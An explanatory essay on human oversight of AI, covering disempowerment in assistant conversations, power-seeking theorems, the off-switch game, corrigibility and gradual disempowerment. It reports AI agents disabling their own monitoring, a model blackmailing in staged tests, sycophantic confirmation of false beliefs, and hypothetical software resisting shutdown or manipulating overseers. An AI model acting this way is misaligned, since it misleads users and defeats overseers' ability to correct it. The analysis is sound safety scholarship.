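People now also ask AI about decisions such as whether to leave a partner, which no test can check the way a laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

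They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not in itself count as disempowerment, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS may be just as able to go where they want.

Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They also looked for evidence that it had.

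| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Share of conversations with evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common form, which concerned beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development.

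False beliefs usually developed because the assistant agreed too readily, and seldom because it made something up. Users brought a suspicion, the assistant confirmed it, and they built on it. When the question was what users should do, the assistant often wrote complete messages for them to send to partners or relatives. Some users sent them and immediately regretted it, saying the words were not their own.

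These rates are approximate because other Claude models did the classifying. More than 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could rate a moderate case as severe and still count as agreeing.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had evidently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values. People apparently noticed the harm when they regretted an action, but not when they had adopted a mistaken belief. A company that relied on these ratings to detect problems would count many of the conversations that led to false beliefs as successes.

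However, training on human preferences may not make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, which scores an assistant's replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. When they chose the reply it scored highest from as many as 32 for each prompt, the share of disempowering answers changed little.

Among the rated interactions, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

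The study cannot establish lasting effects, because it looks at each conversation separately. Somebody whose suspicions Claude confirmed might have talked to a friend the next day and changed their mind, or might have lost touch with that friend. The study also doesn't show whether people who often ask an assistant what to do become worse at deciding for themselves, and it has no comparison group of people who took the same troubles elsewhere. It misses anyone who acted on bad advice and never came back to say so, and the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Settling the question would require following the same people for months, with and without the assistant.

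### Acting

Even people who have noticed a problem and understood it need a response that works. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, stated the general limit as the law of requisite variety. Variety here is the number of different possibilities, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the form given in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, the law is:

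V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety of the outcomes that remain. K is buffering, which is whatever the surroundings absorb without the controller responding.

Suppose a city faces 1,000 kinds of disturbance, its council has ten responses, and there is no buffering. In powers of ten, V(D) is 3 and V(R) is 1, so V(E) is at least 2, which means at least 100 different outcomes. The calculation assumes that the same response to two different disturbances gives two different outcomes. Any one outcome can therefore arise from at most ten disturbances, one for each response, so 1,000 disturbances must produce at least 100 outcomes. If slack in the road network made the disturbances equivalent in groups of five, the minimum would fall to 20.

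The law gives only a minimum, and the council may accept most of the 100 outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web also rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, because it ignores buffering. Its example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, which is normally enough to get it somewhere favourable.

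Switching a system off is useful because the law's assumption then no longer holds. If a council closes a tunnel, no traffic goes through it, whether the reason was a fire, a flood or a faulty sensor. Similarly, the five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash would have stopped sales whatever had set them off. But a shutdown suits only processes that can safely stop. An aircraft in flight has to stay in the air while somebody works out what is wrong, and a city that depends on its traffic software may likewise have to keep it running.

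Chin and colleagues include reaction time in requisite variety, because a response that comes too late is useless. If only two of the council's ten responses could take effect within an hour, the same calculation gives at least 500 different outcomes when disturbances have to be dealt with in that time.

Bainbridge based a practical rule on how quickly a process can fail. If a process can safely run for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build it.

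### How long agents run and how often people stop them

AI agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf, give people fewer opportunities to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for turns in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

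The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined. The longest turns therefore lasted longer than the half-hour that people can watch a quiet display, although a coding agent usually gives them more to look at.

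By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action. New users turned off all of these requests in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving every step to watching for problems.

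That is plausible, but if an agent never asks permission, interrupting it is also the only way people can correct it in the middle of a task. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In about a third, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

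The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Some of the supervision therefore depends on the agent recognising when it is unsure.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. People appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the actions, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

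The figures come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, and about half of the actions were in software engineering. Programmers can usually test code and restore an earlier version, but a council cannot return a city to the state it was in a year earlier. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so they have a lot of work to supervise.

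### Supervising through rules and other machines

Most of these difficulties arise because people try to keep up with a machine, and perhaps they don't need to. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes "management by exception", in which one program assigns work to many agents and a person steps in only when something fails.

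Ashby's law allows this, because the responses do not have to come from a person. A council that orders its software to keep every bus within five minutes of its timetable has made one decision, which the software may carry out in thousands of ways. A second program could check all 10,000 of the software's decisions each hour instead of 60. People would then set the goals and limits and leave the fast responses to machines. They could still be in control by Chin and colleagues' definition.

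But they would have to decide in advance what counts as an exception. If the council's rule covers only late buses, nobody will hear about people who have stopped travelling because the fares or routes no longer suit them. Somebody therefore needs to review the rules regularly, looking at the city itself and not only at the exceptions. The checking program also has to fail in different ways from the program it checks, which is unlikely if both run on the same model.

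The exceptions that reach a person will tend to be the hardest cases, because the machines will have already handled the easy ones. Written procedures cannot cover them all. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training has to cover general problem-solving as well as particular drills. A legal duty to appoint a human overseer would not by itself give that person the practice, time or authority to overrule the machine.

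Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. That expense is hard to defend after several years without a failure. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The managers presumably wanted the efficiency they had paid for, but manual control gave the operators the practice they would need if the automation failed.

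## Whether a system has reasons to resist correction

The obstacles to correcting a system have so far been cost, delay and human error. A system that resisted correction would be another obstacle, and some AI researchers argue that many capable systems would resist it even if nobody designed them to.

Suppose the city's software earns a point for every day on which journeys stay short. If the council switches it off, it earns no more points. A program that planned far enough ahead, and whose model of the world included the switch, would earn more by preventing the council from using it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The program would have the same reason to resist if its goal were cleaner air or fuller car parks. Control of more junctions, money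 and computing power would also help with most of these goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that capable agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and keeping options open, because these help with almost any final goal. To resist being switched off for this reason, a system must plan ahead, have some means of affecting the off switch and have a goal that staying on would serve, but it doesn't need a survival instinct. Software whose goal is to hand control of traffic signals back to council staff by Friday, for example, would serve that goal better by stopping.

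### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function *R* gives each state a number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. They define the power of a state *s* as:

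POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V\*_R*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V\*_R*(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* itself. γ is how much a unit of reward one step later is worth now. E averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state is therefore powerful if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

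Suppose the city's software must choose between being off for good and staying on to pick one of three permanent arrangements of the city. If the reward for each of these four outcomes is a random number between 0 and 1, then on average being off is worth 0.5 and the best of the three arrangements is worth 0.75. These averages are also the power of being off and of staying on.

The theorems cover more than averages. If the four outcomes are given the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in every possible order, only six of the 24 orderings put the highest reward on being off, so an optimal agent stays on in the other 18. If staying on let the agent choose from a thousand arrangements, being off would be best in only one case in 1,001. Turner and colleagues proved that wherever an environment has this kind of symmetry, at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function favour the choice that leaves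 more outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. In the video game Pac-Man, too, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including many that are nothing like the game's own score.

The proofs assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that its policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also do not formalise when an agent that seeks power takes it from others.

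When Turner and colleagues say "most", they count every shuffled reward function equally, but designers don't choose goals at random. A council could deliberately pick one of the six versions in which being off scores highest. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

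The larger difficulty is that nobody trains an optimal policy. Training uses rewards to adjust a system's behaviour, and the finished system need not have reward as its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has made this argument, and calls it an open question whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments support a version of the thesis strong enough to show an existential risk. His criticism of the theorems seems fair, since a bare majority of shuffled reward functions would satisfy them.

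Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that a trained agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received. Many goals fit those rewards equally well and differ only in situations outside training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent that can choose whether to be shut down in a new situation will probably avoid shutdown. This partly answers the objection that designers choose their goals carefully, because that choice determines the agent's goal only for situations the training covered. The proof does not address doubts about whether trained systems have goals of this kind.

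*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. For software that could at most gain control of a few more junctions, the drawbacks of trying might outweigh the benefits.

Developers could also penalise any power-seeking they see during training. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that power often helps a system earn rewards, so the penalties might only teach it to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely.

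### The off-switch game

The agents in these theorems have a definite goal and are certain of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what happens if a robot's goal is to benefit a person but it is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

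Suppose the software is considering closing a street to cars. The closure would be worth +10 to residents with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The software can't tell which, but the council can.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the council allows a good closure and stops a bad one.

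The council's ability to say no is therefore worth 4 to the software. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot of this type never loses by waiting for a rational person to decide, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real councils make mistakes. If the council gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the closure is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε, or 6 − 10ε.

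| Council's error rate | Waiting | Acting without asking | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the software went ahead without waiting, it would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. Because the possible gain and loss are equal here, it should wait for the council only if the council errs less often than that. Software that was 95 per cent sure the closure was right should wait only if the council erred less than 5 per cent of the time. The more confident a system is, the more reliable people must be for it to have a reason to defer to them.

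Sometimes people would want a system to resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But the system's confidence has to be justified. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programmer's error in how a system models rewards can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose a good closure is worth 10 to residents and a bad one -10, and the council misjudges 10 per cent of closures. If a mistake makes the software 99 per cent sure that each closure is good when only 60 per cent are, it will calculate that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting for the council is worth 8.9. It will therefore act, and residents will get 2 on average instead of the 5 they would have got if it had waited.

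Designers can't avoid this by making the software unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful. The game also assumes that waiting does no harm. If the delay left residents 3 units worse off, consulting a council with a 10 per cent error rate would bring no net benefit, and at 10,000 decisions an hour the harm from delay could easily exceed the value of most of the decisions. In the game, the person is also the robot's only source of information about what it should do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that with another source, a robot might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

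### When the system can influence the person's judgement

In the street example, the council knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the person and the AI each know something the other does not. In one, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely.

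| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes acting without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and the two have exactly the same aims.

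If the assistant can pass on everything it knows, the person can safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing only limited communication, made the best assistant defer less often.

An environment optimiser might also influence how people judge its proposals. Suppose the city's software can present any street closure so persuasively that the council always agrees. The closure is then worth 2 to residents, the same as if the software had not asked. Software that aimed to benefit residents would have no reason to persuade a council that errs less than 40 per cent of the time. But if its target is the number of closures that go ahead, an honest proposal to a well-informed council scores 0.6 on average and a persuasive one scores 1. Such software could leave the switch alone and ask permission every time, and the council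 would still lose the benefit of being able to refuse.

A chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to manipulate those users, which suggests that ordinary training can produce such persuasion. Even an assistant with the same goals as the person can gain by tampering with what the person sees, according to a theoretical result by Emmons and others that Garber and colleagues cite.

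The game also assumes that the closure has a fixed value for residents. Some who would have rated it −10 might rate it +10 after a year because they found that they like a quiet street. The people who minded most might also have moved away. If the software's score comes from a survey at the end of the year, both changes count as success.

### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

If a system's own calculations won't reliably lead it to defer, designers could try to make deference a requirement. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea of a corrigible system to address the incentives rational agents have to resist correction. They studied a system with a shutdown button. The system should shut down safely when somebody presses the button, and should not act to prevent or cause the press. It should also build this behaviour into any new system it creates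 and keep it if it modifies itself.

These requirements are hard to meet together. Suppose the software expects to earn 10 points by carrying on. If shutting down earns it nothing, it gains 10 points by blocking the shutdown button. If shutting down earns 15, it gains 5 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by causing a traffic jam. It has no reason to do either only if shutting down earns exactly 10. Researchers call the approach of making these two values equal utility indifference. The values have to match in every situation, although the value of carrying on changes all the time.

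An indifferent system also has no reason to maintain its button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the button as a separate requirement. If maintaining the button lowers the system's score by a hundredth of a point, and the score is otherwise the same whether or not the button works, the system scores higher by letting the button break.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two alternatives to indifference. One is uncertainty, as in the off-switch game. The other is ignorance, which means building a system that acts as if shutdown will never happen. Such a system won't resist shutdown, but it won't prepare for it either. That is a problem in a city, where the software needs to hand over control of the traffic signals safely before it stops.

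*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in its model, a system that simply maximises expected reward would choose some states that people regard as catastrophic over being off. Being off earns zero forever, while those states earn a little more than zero. Designers could instead give obedience a separate score that always outranks performance, but they would still have to define obedience.

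For a city, that means deciding whose instructions count. The software should stop for the council's duty engineer but not for a vandal who gets into the control room. The council and the supplier might disagree, or a newly elected council might want to reverse what the last one ordered. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee who won't accept correction and whom the employer can dismiss. But dismissal only protects a firm that can manage without the employee. A council that shut down a fully corrigible system would still have to live with the changes the system had made to the city and pay for a replacement.

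### Bounded services instead of lasting goals

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions whether advanced AI needs to be an agent with goals of its own. Drexler, an engineer, expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services that perform particular tasks, including creating new services. In a city, one service might forecast tomorrow's traffic, another propose signal timings and a third check them, and council staff would choose between the proposals. Each service finishes when it delivers its work, so deleting the forecasting service afterwards would not make its forecast any worse.

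Drexler argues that high intelligence does not imply broad goals, that not every goal leads to subgoals such as survival, and that a collection of services need not behave like one agent. Turner and colleagues' theory supports part of this. If an agent counts only the reward from its next step, and the rewards for all states are equally uncertain, being off is as likely to be its best choice as staying on. But designers can't be sure of getting such short-sighted behaviour, as Krueger and colleagues showed with Q-learning programs.

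Drexler also argues that judging an advisory system by its clients' results gives it a reason to manipulate their decisions. He suggests that developers could instead have it predict the costs, benefits and risks of each option if the client chose it. The street-closure software would then gain nothing from the council's agreement. Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, and that more research is needed on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among services.

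People may also ask for the behaviour that worries them. Drexler notes that instrumental subgoals can arise as services somebody wants. A council will want traffic software that keeps working after a power cut, so the supplier might add a second program that restarts the first whenever it stops. Unless the supplier also gives the second program a way to detect deliberate shutdowns, it will restart the traffic software after the council turns it off, even though neither program has a goal of surviving.

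AI agents now on sale fit Drexler's picture only partly. Most turns in Claude Code are short, and an agent that has finished its task can't do that task any better by continuing to run. But the longest turns give an agent time to take many steps and run into obstacles. Dividing work into bounded tasks therefore shortens the period in which a system has a reason to resist correction, but doesn't remove the reason. It also would not protect people from losing influence to a network of AI services, even if none of those services ever resisted correction.

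### Persistence or self-preservation

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had overstepped restrictions, and OpenAI could not fully explain its cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). OpenAI suggested that its agents might have shown "benign" over-persistence, meaning they continued a task when they should have stopped. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring.

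Over-persistence and self-preservation overlap. In Russell's coffee example, the robot protects itself only to fetch the coffee, so its self-preservation is a form of persistence in which the obstacle is the off switch. A system that valued survival for its own sake would behave differently in some situations.

| Situation | Persistence on the task | Survival for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction blocks the task but does not threaten the system | Works around it | Has no reason to |
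| Shutdown would leave the task unfinished | Resists | Resists |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Accepts | Resists |
| Shutdown comes while another system takes over the task | Accepts | Resists |

The agents in OpenAI's cases overstepped their restrictions while carrying out tasks. Over-persistence explains this at least as well as self-preservation, and it assumes less, because developers train agents to finish tasks and the explanation requires no further goal. The cases don't rule out self-preservation, since an agent trying to protect itself might also benefit from weaker restrictions. Tests of the last two situations would provide better evidence. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

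Even a system that resisted shutdown in those situations might not have reasoned its way to resisting. In earlier staged tests, Claude resorted to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If that is right, the model was reproducing a familiar story about AI, and different training data could change the behaviour. Over-persistence may be harder to remove, because a developer who trains it away too thoroughly will have an agent that gives up at the first obstacle.

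## Gradual disempowerment: what happens when institutions stop needing people

People can lose influence even when the machines that replace them accept every correction. When a city's bus drivers strike, the buses stop and the council has to negotiate. If the council replaces the drivers with obedient software, it can switch the software off at any time, but the drivers can no longer pressure the council by striking. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many small replacements of this kind could eventually leave people with almost no say over the economy, culture and the state.

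They make six claims, in which "alignment" means the degree to which an institution or an AI system does what people want:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned: people's deliberate actions, such as voting, and the systems' dependence on human work and thought.
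3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, both become weaker, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, particularly together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

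Kulveit and colleagues call this last outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Few people would dispute that markets sometimes reward harm or that money influences politics. It is much less certain that people's influence depends on their usefulness, or that AI will replace most of what people do.

### Explicit and implicit influence

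People influence institutions explicitly when they act to change them, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. They influence an institution implicitly, without having to campaign, when it must take account of them because it needs their work or cooperation. A bus company must offer wages and hours that enough drivers will accept, and the city must have homes that drivers can afford, or the buses won't run.

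Kulveit and colleagues suggest that implicit influence may matter more than explicit influence, at least over the state, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. The two kinds of influence also depend on each other. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. An election result takes effect because officials, judges, police officers and soldiers carry it out, and a president who lost and refused to leave would need many of them to cooperate. A country could therefore keep its elections unchanged while losing some of what makes their results binding.

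### The economy, culture and the state

AI could replace people as workers and make them less important as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of US output and payments for labour at about 60 per cent. The figures overlap because households earn much of what they spend by working. Shops reliably sell coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages and customers have wages to spend. If companies paid for AI instead of workers, less money would reach households unless governments redistributed it. Companies would then have less reason to make what households want.

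Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI. Training a person takes years, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, and it pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for software. If companies and students expect automation, they may also stop investing in skills, which leaves fewer people able to compete with AI. Earlier technologies replaced workers too, but they left people with more complex tasks to move into. For example, a calculator does the arithmetic while a person decides what to calculate, but AI can increasingly do both.

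Workers would lose much of the power they have from striking and from refusing to work for employers they disapprove of. An industry that struggles to recruit because people find it harmful could use AI to do the work instead.

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, including beliefs, values and habits as well as art and media. They treat it as evolving, with ideas and practices competing to spread. Until now, these have all needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so an idea could spread without benefiting people. It could also spread so fast that people had little time to learn to resist it.

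People would adopt these systems for understandable reasons. An AI companion is endlessly patient, and an AI tutor is cheap and adapts to each pupil. Once enough conversation and entertainment pass through AI, anyone who avoids using it misses out on a lot.

"Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is an early example of an idea that AI helps to spread. People shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce the same behaviour in models from other companies. The harm has been small, and people did much of the spreading, so the case shows only the beginning of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their argument is also hardest to test for culture, because culture shapes what people want, and a survey will show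 that people like a culture if it has changed them until they do.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed governments to become more responsive to their citizens. AI could do much of the work and generate much of the revenue. Governments would have reason to allow this, because software works faster than officials and rival states might otherwise overtake them. A ruler might also prefer software because it doesn't take bribes or build its own power base. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government that relies on them has to consider whether they will. Obedient machines would remove that check, and automated surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew large enough to put pressure on it.

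The effect on tax revenue can be put into figures. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output:

maximum labour tax revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share. The elasticity ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60 per cent of income, the maximum is about 46 per cent of output. If labour's share falls to 15 per cent, the maximum falls to about 14 per cent. The government would then have to raise most of its money elsewhere, most obviously from the companies that own the AI.

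### Richer, but with a smaller share

People could lose influence while becoming better off. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people direct 70 and automated systems direct 30. Output then grows to 1,000 units, of which people direct 150. People direct more than twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 70 to 15 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

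Gradual disempowerment might be hard to recognise as a problem. Economic output would grow fast, and crime might fall while public services improved. People would still vote, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the effect on culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence within modern states.

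Whether this would be a catastrophe depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fall, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources towards ends it had chosen. Someone who cares more about living well than about steering civilisation might accept that loss, as long as it went no further.

Disempowerment could go further if people and machines compete for the same scarce resources. Suppose the amount of land is fixed, and people and machines each spend a fifth of their budgets on it.

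| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Part that people direct | 70 | 150 |
| People's spending on land | 14 | 30 |
| Automated systems' spending on land | 6 | 170 |
| Price of all the land | 20 | 200 |
| Share of the land that people get | 70% | 15% |

The price of land has risen tenfold, so people spend more than twice as much on it as before but get less than a quarter as much land. To keep the amount they had, they would need to spend at least 140 of their 150 units, and their extra bids would push the price up further. They would still need land for homes and food, even though entertainment and medical advice might be almost free by then.

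Kulveit and colleagues call it absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. People might be outbid for land, energy and materials, and companies might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on because other customers pay better. Critch's production web scenario ends similarly.

The land calculation assumes that everything goes to the highest bidder. Governments can reserve land for homes and farms, ration electricity or give people money. New power stations can also increase the supply of energy, though not of land. So the argument that people would go short depends on both the economy and the state failing them.

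### How the three systems pull one another along

These systems can correct one another, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harmful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could likewise spend some of those profits opposing restrictions, and so profit further. Several of the largest social media platforms already belong to companies that invest heavily in AI.

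Attempts to protect people in one system can leave them more exposed in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments make up for lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer needs them for revenue. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it more control over what they read and say. Giving voters more direct power would tie the state more closely to public opinion, which AI may be shaping.

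How much this matters depends on whether the connections mostly amplify a loss or mostly repair it. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence over each system and, if the systems did not interact, would lose 20 points in each over 20 years, at one point a year. If people also lose influence over each system every year equal to a tenth of the average loss accumulated in the others, they lose 57 points in each over the same period. If the connections instead repair a tenth of the accumulated loss every year, the loss never exceeds ten points. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. There is evidence of both effects, since the tobacco campaign amplified a loss but governments in many countries later restricted smoking.

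People could gradually lose control without anyone planning it. A company automates to cut costs, a government automates to keep up with a rival, and a lonely person talks to a chatbot because it helps. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because the designers have reasons to replace people.

### Easily measured goals

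Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, begins *What failure looks like* (2019) with a different problem: machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police force could test a hundred ways of reducing complaints about crime and keep whichever worked best, but it has no equally quick way to test whether residents are safer. At first, the easiest way to reduce complaints might be to reduce crime. As its methods improve, the force might find it easier to hide its failures or discourage people from complaining. It would then be improving its score through steering, as a feed does when it drives away the users it cannot predict.

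Christiano expects people to notice such failures for a time and choose better measures. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to do this unaided, so they use AI to find the corrections as well, and that AI also learns by trial and error to satisfy something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really are getting richer for a while, informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may be no particular moment when they agree that something is.

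Christiano's account adds a reason to doubt the 15 per cent in the invented economy. In it, investors still own shares and try to use their profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. People might officially direct 150 units but actually decide how far fewer are used.

The two accounts disagree about the remedy. Christiano describes what happens if researchers fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if researchers succeed, because an AI that faithfully serves a company may still put the company's workers out of work.

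The second half of Christiano's account describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only because that is the best way to get it. During a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, many automated systems might fail together, and the influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating once they had more to gain from the aftermath than from behaving well. This scenario requires AI with the kind of goals that the power-seeking theorems assume, and Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems.

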